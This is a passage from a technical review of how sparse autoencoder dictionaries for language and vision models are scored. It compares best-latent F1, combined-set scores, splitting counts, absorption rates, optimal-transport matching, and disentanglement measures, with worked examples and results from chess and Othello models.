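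For the JumpReLU SAEs on CLIP vectors of birds, the single-latent score slowly fell as the dictionary grew, while the set score dipped at 256 latents and then rose up to 4,096. The wider dictionaries matched the labels better, but with more than one latent per label, so a researcher who looked only at single latents would conclude that they matched worse. This is the best argument in the experiment for scoring sets, although the other designs behaved differently. On the same vectors, BatchTopK peaked at 512 latents, Matryoshka at 256 and Top-K at 2,048.

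Klotz and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each label directly on the image vectors to estimate what a perfect dictionary could reach. On the bird photographs, even sets of three latents scored well below this estimate for every SAE. The vectors therefore contained information about the labels that three latents could not supply.

### Any, all or a weighted sum

Joining latents by "or" works when each latent covers some of a concept's examples, but not for the "striped belly" of Klotz and colleagues. In the earlier set of photographs, matching pursuit would pick the stripes latent first. That latent fires on all 100 striped bellies, so the residual would be empty and the search would end. Stopping there avoids the drop in F1 from adding the belly latent, but the method can't find the perfect rule, which requires both latents to fire.

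Something similar seems to have happened with a real label, "orange upperparts". Three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the chosen latents showed birds whose orange was on the underside, so those latents were responding to the colour regardless of its location. Adding a latent for upperparts could help only if the rule required both colour and upperparts latents to fire. Likewise, "yellow head" and "yellow throat" can usefully share a latent for yellow only under an "and" rule.

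The published formula for the average score joins the latents with the symbol for "and". This is probably a misprint, because the algorithm, the surrounding text and a later test with edited images all use "or". The four L latents would score zero instead of 1.0 if someone implemented the formula as printed.

Zhang and colleagues do join latents by "and", and their results show where that rule helps. They studied tokens beginning with each letter in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. For each letter they took a latent that represents it and then required up to four more latents to fire as well. They also tried a narrower concept, tokens that begin with the letter and have a space in front. For this they joined the letter's latent to the latent that best detects a leading space. The average F1 scores were:

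| SAE type, width and L0 | Letter, one latent | Letter, up to five latents | Letter and space, best single latent | Letter and space, two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, 4,000, L0 40 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Top-K, 65,000, L0 40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Top-K, 65,000, L0 160 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Top-K, 65,000, L0 640 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| ReLU, 65,000, L0 187 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

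For "letter and space", which is itself an "and", two latents clearly beat one in every SAE except the densest. For the letter alone, extra latents added little except where L0 was high. In the second row's SAE, the letter's latent is fairly precise, at 0.80, but more specific latents fire in its place on 35% of the letter's tokens. Requiring further latents to fire cannot recover those tokens, so they add little there. At an L0 of 640, the main problem is instead that the latent fires far too widely, with a precision of 0.16, and other latents help to rule out some of the false firings.

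The same dependence on L0 appeared in their image and review data. In sparse SAEs, F1 usually fell as the number of latents required to fire increased. At intermediate L0, F1 rose and then fell, and in dense SAEs it rose slowly. A score that combines latents with "and" therefore tends to show gains from combining them in dense dictionaries and losses in sparse ones.

Because ReLU latents have flat boundaries, whether "and" or "or" can recover a concept depends on how its examples are arranged. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of examples, suitable latents joined by "and" can pick out a concept exactly if no other example lies inside the region spanned by the concept's own examples. For "or", no example of the concept may lie inside the region spanned by all the other examples. A concept surrounded by others therefore calls for "and", while one that surrounds others calls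 for "or". Meeting these conditions shows only that suitable latents could exist, and training may not produce them.

The joining rule also affects which search method works. Zhang and colleagues ranked latents by their individual F1 and joined the top ones. On synthetic data, this came close to the best F1 found by exhaustive search, though it used more latents. The same method did badly for Klotz and colleagues. Overlapping latents are useful under "and" because each can rule out different false firings, but under "or" they catch few new cases and add all their false firings.

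A weighted sum can reproduce either rule. If each latent counts as 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, a threshold of 0.5 on the sum of the four L latents means "any fires", and a threshold of 1.5 on the sum of stripes and bellies means "both fire". Both sums score 1.0. With actual activation strengths, the "both fire" version is less reliable, because a stripes latent firing at strength 2 would pass the threshold on its own.

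Parts of speech give some idea of how much weights can matter. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) studied an SAE with 131,072 latents for the language model LLaMA-3-8B. They used English texts in which every word has one of 17 labels, such as noun, verb or punctuation. For each label, they fitted a linear classifier, ranked the latents by their positive weights, and added latents from the top of the ranking until 95% of the words with that label activated at least one of them. This took 34 latents for nouns, 60 for proper nouns and 16 for prepositions.

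Under the "any fires" rule, these groups fired on nearly all the words they should have, but also on many others. On short test sentences such as "I see the dog", recall was 0.94 and precision 0.19. On held-out ordinary text, the figures imply that a noun activated 2.8 of the 17 groups on average, and an interjection about 10. Bondielli and colleagues then pooled the groups and trained a weighted classifier on the 498 different latents they contained. It labelled 89% of words correctly, about as many as a classifier with access to all the latents, and for nouns its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.87.

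The contrast between 0.19 and 0.92 overstates the case against "or", partly because the two figures come from different texts. Bondielli and colleagues also built the groups for recall alone, without a step like the one in matching pursuit that rejects a latent for firing on the wrong words. The weighted classifier had other advantages besides its weights, because it had to choose exactly one label per word and could use the verb latents as evidence against a noun.

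Weights also make a combination harder to read. If latents are like a vocabulary, people should be able to understand combinations of them, as they can with "any of these four latents" or "both of these latents". They can't understand a weighted sum of 498 latents. Even subtracting one latent from another often gives something that is hard to describe. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents that fire together much more often than chance and asked a language model to describe the tokens on which both fire. In one pair, one latent fired on forms of "add", the other on verbs of arranging and sorting, and both on verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete". For 31% of the pairs, the description picked out the shared tokens with an F1 above 0.7 on new examples. For tokens on which one latent of a pair fired without the other, descriptions reached that score in only 1% to 4% of cases.

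## The case for measuring how the concept is divided

A best-latent score and a combined-set score both measure how much of a concept a dictionary recovers. Some researchers also want to measure how the dictionary divides the concept, because very different divisions can get the same recovery score. Imagine three dictionaries that each have a latent firing on 300 of the earlier 400 L words and on nothing else. They differ in how they treat the other 100 words:

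- The case-split dictionary has one latent for lowercase l, which catches the 300, and another for capital L, which catches the 100.
- The absorbing dictionary has a general L latent with 100 exceptions. The exceptions share nothing but the letter, and each has its own latent, such as one for "lion".
- The incomplete dictionary has no latent that responds to the other 100 words.

The best single latent has an F1 of 0.86 in all three dictionaries. The best set with no limit on size scores 1.0 in both the case-split and the absorbing dictionary, and the best set of two latents scores 0.86 in both the absorbing and the incomplete dictionary. None of these scores distinguishes all three. Computing the set score at every size would, but that already measures how the concept is divided.

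These differences matter to a user. In the case-split dictionary, the user only needs to watch two latents, both easy to describe. In the absorbing dictionary, the label "begins with L" fails on words that nobody could predict, and catching those words takes 100 more latents. In the incomplete dictionary, no set of latents will catch the missed words.

### Counting splits in the first-letter study

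Chanin and colleagues based two measures of division on first-letter spelling. Every token has an unambiguous label, its first letter, and researchers can also prompt the language model for that letter to test whether a latent affects the model's output. The prompts give a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and stop just before the first letter of a new word.

For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses the whole activation vector at the word. The probe shows which words' first letters can be recovered from the vector, and its weights give a direction for the letter. They then tested the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and their own SAEs for two other small language models. No Gemma Scope SAE had first-letter latents that matched the probe's F1.

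To count splits, Chanin and colleagues fitted k-sparse probes with k from 1 to 15. They counted an extra latent as part of a split if going from k to k + 1 latents raised F1 by more than 0.03. In the SAE with separate latents for lowercase l and capital L, F1 rose by about 0.08 from one latent to two and by less than 0.01 at each later step. For the letter N, no step raised F1 by as much as 0.01. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well, and they chose 0.03 as roughly the middle.

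Adding the four clean L latents from the earlier example one at a time gives F1 scores of 0.40, 0.67, 0.86 and 1.00. Each addition raises F1 by well over 0.03, so the rule correctly counts four. In the absorbing dictionary, adding the "lion" latent to the general one raises F1 by less than 0.002, so the count stays at one, as intended. The rule is meant to find a few large pieces, and a separate measure covers the small exceptions.

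The rule is less reliable when a concept breaks into many pieces of similar size. If 50 latents each caught a different eight of the 400 L words, the steps would fall below 0.03 after the eighth latent, and the rule would count eight latents instead of 50. The threshold also gets stricter as the existing latents catch more words. A new latent has to add ten words to count if the existing ones catch 100 of the 400 without error, and 19 if they catch 300.

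### Measuring absorption

The absorption rate covers the exceptions. Chanin and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Use the splitting rule to find the main latents for the letter.
2. Find the words on which none of the main latents fires, although the linear probe recognises the letter.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
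4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words with that letter that the probe recognises.

If the probe recognises all 400 L words and all 100 exceptions pass the test in step 4, the absorbing dictionary has an absorption rate of 25%. The case-split dictionary has a rate of zero, because one of its two main latents always fires. The incomplete dictionary also has a rate of zero, because no other latent takes over.

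The word "short" shows why step 4 uses effects as well as directions. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "begins with S" direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the direction. Removing it lowered the model's score for S by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues deleted the S direction from the latent beforehand, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect, which shows that the model was using the latent's S information.

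Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, so changing the width or sparsity does not seem to prevent it. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Splitting was also more common at low L0. Absorption varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers.

These rates are probably too low. The method misses words where the main latent fires weakly rather than not at all, and words where several latents take over together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the activations at the original word has little effect.

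### Absorption without ablation

SAEBench, the test suite by Karvonen and colleagues, includes a version of this test that works at every layer. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that this version directly calculates how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, instead of removing latents (ablation). If p is that direction, latent i contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · p), and the whole activation vector a contributes a · p.

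SAEBench reports two numbers for each letter, which *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes as the mean absorption fraction and the full absorption rate. The fraction includes partial absorption. If the general L latent supplies 7 units of the L direction on the word "lion" and the "lion" latent supplies 3, the fraction for that word is 30%. A word counts as fully absorbed only if the main latents are inactive. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which extends the test from letters to families of concepts, also requires one other latent to supply at least 40% of the direction, so three latents supplying 30% each would not qualify. Chanin and colleagues had already suggested both changes. They recommend the partial version for judging the overall level of absorption and the strict one for judging whether a latent works as a classifier.

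The contribution-based version may report absorption that the model does not use. Jakub Dvořák's blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* applied both versions to whether a word is capitalised. The contribution-based version found a single dominant substitute latent on 12% of 130 candidate words, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation version found none on 727 candidate words in Gemma-2-2B or on 273 in Gemma-2-9B. The larger model did the task with 91% accuracy, and the ablation version did detect absorption in spelling at the same layer.

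This doesn't yet prove that the contribution-based version over-reports absorption. The 95% intervals for 12% and 3% overlap slightly, and the test covers one well-sampled property in one family of models. The ablation version is also a doubtful reference, because it misses cases where several latents share the effect, and Dvořák suspects that capitalisation is spread over several latents. The ablation rate for spelling also rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy on the task rose from 53% to 97%, while the contribution-based rate stayed near 60%. Still, the 3% for a random direction is a good reason to publish that baseline next to any absorption rate.

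The word "absorption" also covers several questions. *HiPACE* (2026) separates whether a dictionary contains a direction for the general concept, whether a more specific latent fires on a given input, and whether a latent skips some of its concept's cases. The first-letter measure addresses the last of these, so a dictionary can have a good direction for "begins with L" and still get a high absorption rate.

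### How well the two numbers separate SAEs

Papers that propose new SAE designs now report both measures. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the SAEBench test with the same threshold of 0.03 for splits. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, used both measures to test a training penalty meant to reduce splitting and absorption. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with five runs of each design, and report these averages with 95% intervals:

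| SAE design | Latents per letter | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.191 ± 0.024 |
| Matryoshka | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.082 ± 0.020 |
| C²R | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.066 ± 0.019 |

BatchTopK has by far the most absorption and Matryoshka the least. Matryoshka's interval doesn't overlap with C²R's, although Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the best on absorption when discussing these runs. Elsewhere they acknowledge Matryoshka's lower absorption and point out that its reconstructions are less accurate.

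The splitting counts don't distinguish the designs, because all four intervals overlap. With 26 letters, one extra latent for one letter raises the average by 0.04, so BatchTopK and C²R differ by only one or two latents across the alphabet. On the language model Qwen3-8B, all four designs had the same count, 1.1154, or 29 latents for 26 letters. First letters may be a poor test of splitting, since the only obvious way to divide most of them is into upper and lower case. A concept with more natural parts, such as punctuation, would let the count vary more.

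### Transporting one dictionary onto another

Counting splits requires a threshold. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova and colleagues avoid one by calculating what share of a latent in one dictionary corresponds to each latent in another. They use optimal transport, a method for finding the way to move material from one set of piles to another with the least work.

Each latent is a pile. Its size is its energy, the average of its squared activation z² when all directions have length one, divided by the total for the dictionary. The cost of moving material between two latents depends on how similarly they fire:

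similarity = E[z z′] / √(E[z²] E[z′²])

cost = 2 × (1 − similarity)

Here z and z′ are the activations of the two latents on the same input, and E is the average over inputs. The similarity is 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together.

A transport plan is a table with a row for each latent in one dictionary and a column for each latent in the other. Each entry is the amount moved from the row's latent to the column's latent. Each row must add up to the pile size of its latent, and so must each column. The method picks the plan that minimises the total cost plus a small penalty on concentrated plans, which makes the solution unique. Dividing a row by its total gives the fraction of that latent sent to each counterpart.

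Suvorikova and colleagues derive the plan for an idealised split. A parent latent in one dictionary fires with strength z. In the other dictionary, several latents with the same direction divide the parent's inputs, and each fires with strength z on its own part. If a part holds a share s of the parent's energy, then E[z z′] and E[z′²] both equal s × E[z²]. The similarity is therefore s/√s = √s, and the plan assigns a fraction s of the parent to that part.

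With four equal parts, each part holds a quarter of the parent's energy and has a similarity of 0.5 with the parent. If one part holds 70% of the energy and the other three hold 10% each, the similarities are about 0.84, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.32. A method that looked only for the nearest counterpart would report the 0.84 and miss the other three.

Absorption produces a different pattern. Suppose one dictionary has separate latents for "begins with S" and "short", and a second has absorbed the S direction into its "short" latent. The first dictionary's S latent then sends most of its energy to its counterpart in the second and the rest to the absorbing latent. In the earlier calculation, "short" made up 1% of inputs and other S words 6%, so the S latent would send one seventh of its energy, about 14%, to the absorbing latent.

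These fractions are shares of energy, which can differ from shares of cases. If a parent fires at strength 1 on 300 lowercase words and at strength 2 on 100 capitalised ones, the capitalised words make up 25% of the cases but 57% of the energy.

The fractions are also less direct evidence of a split than the idealised model suggests. That model has a single parent that can send material only to its own parts, so the rules on row and column totals determine the result, whatever the similarities are. In a full dictionary, all the latents compete for the same counterparts. A latent with 2% of its dictionary's energy can send at most half of it to a counterpart with 1%, even if the two always fire in proportion. The other half must go to other counterparts, which looks like a split.

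The method compares two dictionaries and uses no labels, so scoring "begins with L" requires a reference dictionary that contains the concept. The reference also needs latents for everything else, because a single L latent on its own would have to be matched to every latent in the other dictionary, in proportion to each one's energy, including those unrelated to L. With synthetic data, the ground-truth features can serve as the reference, but for a real language model it would usually be another SAE, which may itself have divided the concept.

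### Completeness and the mutual information gap

Researchers were measuring how concepts are divided among a network's units before SAEs became common. In work on disentanglement, they generated data from known factors, such as an object's colour and size, and checked whether a network had learned a separate unit for each factor. Two measures from 2018 test whether a single unit encodes a factor.

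Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It trains a model to predict each factor from the learned units and records how important each unit is for the prediction. Completeness is high when the importance for a factor is concentrated in one unit. If rᵢ is unit i's share of the importance and n is the number of units, then:

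completeness = 1 − (r₁ log(1/r₁) + r₂ log(1/r₂) + …) / log n

The result is 1 if a single unit has all the importance and 0 if all n units share it equally. Conversely, the disentanglement part of DCI measures whether each unit matters for only one factor.

Ricky Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap. Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the factor. The gap is the difference in mutual information between the two most informative units, divided by the total uncertainty about the factor. A gap of 1 means that one unit determines the factor and no other unit is informative about it.

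Both measures have problems with SAEs. In a dictionary of only the four clean L latents, completeness is 0, as it should be for an even split. For the same split, it is 0.86 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.88 in one of 65,536, because the formula compares the split with a division among all the latents in the dictionary. Completeness therefore rises with width even if the division stays the same. The mutual information gap is 0 for the four latents at any width, because they are equally informative. But it is also 0 for a perfect L latent with an exact duplicate, so it can't distinguish a split concept from a duplicated latent.

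Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested measures of this kind on artificial codes whose relation to the true factors they had set themselves. They wanted a score to meet four conditions:

- It should not change merely because the true factors are correlated.
- It should be perfect exactly when the code recovers every independent factor.
- It should not change merely because the code has more units.
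- It should be near zero for a random code.

The mutual information gap failed the first three conditions and partly met the fourth. The disentanglement part of DCI, which was the part tested, failed the condition on the number of units and partly met the others. Its score for codes that mixed all the factors rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten. This is a serious problem when scoring SAEs, which usually have far more latents than a test has labelled concepts.

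Disentanglement also can't detect splitting. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over its own group of units, the score stayed near 1 because every unit still belonged to only one factor. Their main experiments didn't test completeness, but the calculation for the four L latents suggests that it is just as sensitive to the number of units.

### Ranking dictionaries by several numbers

A common objection is that nobody can tell from a profile of numbers which dictionary to use. The three dictionaries from the start of this section show that the problem is real. The table assumes 16,384 latents and defines a latent's importance as its share of the L words that the dictionary catches.

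| Measure | Case-split | Absorbing | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-latent F1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| F1 of the best set of any size | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Splitting count | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Absorption rate | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| DCI completeness | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The incomplete dictionary misses a quarter of the words but scores highest on completeness, because completeness measures only how a dictionary divides the words it recovers. The absorbing dictionary has a higher mutual information gap than the case-split one, even though most users would probably prefer two latents that are easy to describe to one with 100 unpredictable exceptions. Averaging the rows would hide these conflicts.

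A ranking needs no weights when one design does better on every measure of interest. In tests on GPT-2 Small, *Tree SAE* reports less splitting and less absorption for both Tree and Matryoshka SAEs than for Top-K SAEs. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which build up their reconstruction in steps, did worse than Top-K on both measures but had the most accurate reconstructions, so the choice between Matching Pursuit and Top-K depends on what the SAE is for.

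The intended use usually determines which scores matter. Someone building an alarm that watches one latent can set a minimum F1 and choose the SAE with the least absorption among those that meet it. Someone who wants latents with accurate descriptions also needs low absorption but can accept a few splits. Chanin and colleagues don't consider the split into lowercase l and capital L necessarily a fault, because both latents are easy to identify and some tasks may need them separately.

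The objection is stronger for leaderboards and automatic tuning, which need a single number. Someone then has to decide how much more absorption to accept in return for one fewer split, and no measure of division can settle that. Using a best-latent score doesn't avoid the decision, because it gives all three dictionaries the same 0.86 and so gives their differences no weight.

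## Does a combined score hide weak individual features?

Four latents that each catch a different quarter of the L words get a combined score of 1.0. Forty latents that each catch a different fortieth would get the same score, even though each is nearly useless as an L detector. How much a combined score can hide depends on the number of latents in the set, the mistakes they make, and how the test picks them.

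### How large the gap can be

Suppose a concept has N cases, and M latents each fire on a different N/M of them and on nothing else. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/M, so:

F1 = 2 × 1 × (1/M) / (1 + 1/M) = 2 / (M + 1)

Under the "any fires" rule, the set of M latents catches all N cases without error, so it scores 1.0 for any M. The best single latent scores 0.40 when M is 4, 0.05 when M is 40, and 0.005 when M is 400. If there are 400 L words, the dictionary with M = 400 has one latent per word and none that a person would call an L latent.

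França, Felipe and Menasché (2026), in *Visualizing Coalition Formation*, prove the same formula for image segmentation. Their method sorts a photograph's pixels into groups, which they compare with an object that a person has outlined. On 100 photographs, the best single group had an average F1 of 0.488, and the best union they found averaged 0.828. They conclude that a low single-group score may mean only that the method has split a recoverable object into several groups. The formula also implies that a union can score perfectly even if none of its groups scores well. At the method's finest setting, every pixel is its own group, so a union of groups can reproduce any outline, and a perfect score would not be evidence that the method had found the object.

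If M latents together catch every case without error, at least one of them must catch at least 1/M of the cases, also without error, so its F1 is at least 2/(M + 1). The best latent scores this minimum when the latents divide the cases equally. When the combined score is perfect, the best latent's F1 is at least 0.5 in a set of three, 0.33 in a set of five and 0.18 in a set of ten. The other latents can score much lower. If three latents catch 380, 10 and 10 of the 400 L words, their F1 scores are 0.97, 0.05 and 0.05.

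Real latents also fire on wrong words. Suppose each of the four L latents fires on 25 words that begin with other letters, as well as on its own 100 L words. Its precision falls to 0.8 and its F1 to 0.38. The combined score depends on whether the latents make the same mistakes:

| Latents | L words each | Wrong words each | Best-latent F1 | Combined F1, different mistakes | Combined F1, same mistakes |
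|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 10 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

A set of four latents fires on 400 L words and 100 others if the latents make different mistakes, but on only 25 others if they make the same ones, because the "any fires" rule counts a shared mistake once. With 40 latents, each can be wrong on 25 of its 35 firings and the set still scores 0.97, provided they all make the same 25 mistakes. So a combined score can hide latents that are usually wrong, as well as latents that are precise but rarely fire.

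### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) reported both kinds of score for two small language models that play board games. They chose games because a program can check a long list of concepts about the board. One model was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs. Both models were given only lists of moves, never a board. The concepts were statements such as "there is a white knight on f3", which gives 768 concepts for chess (64 squares and 12 kinds of piece) and 128 for Othello. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

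Their best-latent score is called coverage. For each concept, it takes the highest F1 that any latent reaches at any of ten thresholds, which run from zero to 90% of the latent's maximum activation. It then averages these scores over all concepts.

Their combined score, board reconstruction, works as follows:

1. For each concept, use 1,000 games to find every latent that is right at least 95% of the time when it fires. A latent may qualify for several concepts.
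2. On 1,000 other games, mark a piece as present if any latent that qualified for it fires.
3. Compute the F1 of the reconstructed board against the real one, ignoring empty squares, and average over positions.

The best results for each score were:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
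| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An appendix gives lower figures for the same chess concepts, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. Reconstruction is still higher than coverage, but the differing figures make the size of the gap uncertain.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to latents that respond to a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent fires only when both pieces are present, so it is precise for each piece but misses every position that has only one of them.

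The precision filter admits such latents because it sets no minimum for recall. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 2,000 positions, and a latent fires on 20 positions, 19 of which have the knight there. Its precision is 0.95, so it qualifies, although its recall is under 0.01 and its F1 is 0.02. A hundred latents like this, each firing on different positions, would detect 1,900 of the 2,000 cases with 100 false firings, giving a combined F1 of 0.95.

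The filter can also make the combined score lower than the best-latent score. The appendix lists 12 properties of the whole chessboard, such as whether the player to move is in check. Reconstruction was higher than coverage for six of them, lower for five and equal for one. For "the player to move can give check", the best latent had an F1 of 0.54, but reconstruction was only 0.27 because few latents were precise enough to qualify.

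Even so, the combined score was more informative than coverage for that property. On the model with random weights, coverage was 0.52, almost as high as on the trained model, while reconstruction, the combined score, was 0.03. The random model's coverage may have come from a latent that fires on every position, which would reach an F1 of 0.52 if the property held in about 35% of positions. Such a latent would fail the precision filter.

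The choice of labels also affects the score. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a latent that tracks the move number can predict much of the board. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares were included, but 0.01 when they were excluded, as they are in the results above.

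### Two scores or two tasks

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), who ran the same tests on the Othello model in *From States to Dynamics*, warn that coverage and reconstruction are different tasks. The rise from 0.48 to 0.85 therefore does not isolate the benefit of combining latents. Coverage gives each concept equal weight and uses a separately chosen latent for each. Reconstruction pools the results for all squares and positions, so common pieces count for more, and it uses every latent that passes the filter.

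Averaging F1 over concepts can give a very different score from pooling all the cases, even when no latents are combined. Suppose a dictionary has a perfect latent for one concept with 900 cases and no latent for another with 100. The average F1 over the two concepts is 0.50. Pooled over all 1,000 cases, precision is 1, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.95.

The way the Othello test calculates coverage adds to the gap. According to Cao and colleagues, the test divides the coverage total by 192 concepts but does not score the 64 that are about empty squares, so coverage cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.667. Their best dictionaries reach about 0.5, which corresponds to an average F1 of about 0.75 over the 128 scored concepts. They kept the uncorrected values to allow comparison with the 2024 results. If the 2024 figure of 0.52 has the same ceiling, its corrected value is 0.78, much closer to the 0.95 for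 reconstruction.

Cao and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs with 8,192 latents each, choosing versions with an L0 as close as possible to 219. Reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so sparsity and width together don't determine how well a dictionary's latents collectively recover the board.

To measure what combining latents adds, a test would have to score the best single latent and the best set on the same concept, with the same thresholds and averaging. The experiment by Klotz and colleagues with sets of up to three latents comes much closer to this than the board-game tests do.

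### Sets that fit by chance

A search over sets of latents has many more opportunities to find a match by chance than a search over single latents. Increasing a dictionary from 4,096 to 65,536 latents gives 16 times as many single latents but about 4,096 times as many possible sets of three, for a total of about 47 trillion sets.

Greedy searches examine only a tiny fraction of these sets, but choosing among many latents still inflates their scores. In the earlier example of 65,536 latents firing at random, a few fired on three or more of the concept's ten cases, for an F1 of roughly 0.26. After a search picks one that fires on three, on average about two other latents fire on three of the remaining seven. Adding one of them raises F1 to about 0.34. Around 40 latents fire on two of the last four cases, and adding the one with the fewest false firings raises F1 to about 0.38. On fresh data,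 the expected F1 of the three together is below 0.02.

Scoring on fresh data removes the effect of chance correlations in the original sample but, as with single latents, it doesn't help when a random latent in the dictionary happens to have a real correlation with the concept.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well SAEs score when much of what they would normally learn is random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 latents on Llama-3-8B. They then compared these with three restricted versions, trained on the same data:

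- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, and the SAE learns only its activation thresholds and its decoder.

They tested all versions with k-sparse probes on five kinds of task, including sentiment and language identification. For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracies over three training runs were:

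| SAE | One latent | Five latents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate probe scores, for which guessing would give 0.5. They also use the five-latent results to answer an objection from people who favour combined scores, that SAEs may learn concepts in groups of latents rather than one at a time. With five latents, the best restricted version scored only 3.0% to 7.9% below the fully trained SAE across two SAE designs and three layers. In their view, trained SAEs show little advantage even when their latents are judged in groups.

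The comparison with a frozen decoder is less damaging than it looks, because a probe reads the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and the frozen-decoder SAE has a trained encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE, the accuracy of five-latent probes hardly changed, from 0.858 to 0.857. An SAE with a frozen random encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline for probes. The trained SAE beats this baseline by 8 points with one latent and 12 with five. That lead is still modest, since with five latents the baseline achieves about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

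The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept's direction, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in this model.

The results give no reason to distrust combined scores more than best-latent scores. In five of the six comparisons, the trained SAE's lead over the best restricted version was larger with five latents than with one. Korznikov and colleagues used only one width per model, so they didn't directly test whether the baseline rises with width. Klotz and colleagues tested this and found that the baseline does rise.

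The same study also ran two tests that didn't use probes. In the first, a language model described what a latent responds to and then predicted from the description where it fires. The predictions were right 88% of the time for soft-frozen BatchTopK SAEs and 90% for fully trained ones. The second test swapped latent values between inputs to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72. Random starting directions evidently don't prevent good scores on these tests, although soft-frozen latents can still learn a good deal.

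The study's clearest example of latents that succeed together but are weak individually comes from synthetic data. Reconstruction accuracy is a combined score because all the active latents contribute to it. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional data from 3,200 ground-truth features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the data, but only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of the features by the same standard, so good individual latents were possible on this data.

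When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-K recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Comparing only the reconstructions would have made the four designs look equal.

### What the safeguards catch

Researchers who use combined scores rely on several safeguards. Most of them work against chance fits, and few help with weak members:

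| Safeguard | Effect on chance fits | Effect on weak members |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on held-out data | Removes luck with the sample, not luck with the dictionary | None |
| A small limit k on the size of the set | Leaves fewer sets to search | Guarantees one fairly good latent if the score is high |
| Stopping when F1 no longer rises | Keeps out latents that add nothing on the search data | None |
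| Requiring a minimum rise in F1 | Keeps out small lucky gains | Lowers the score of a concept in many pieces |
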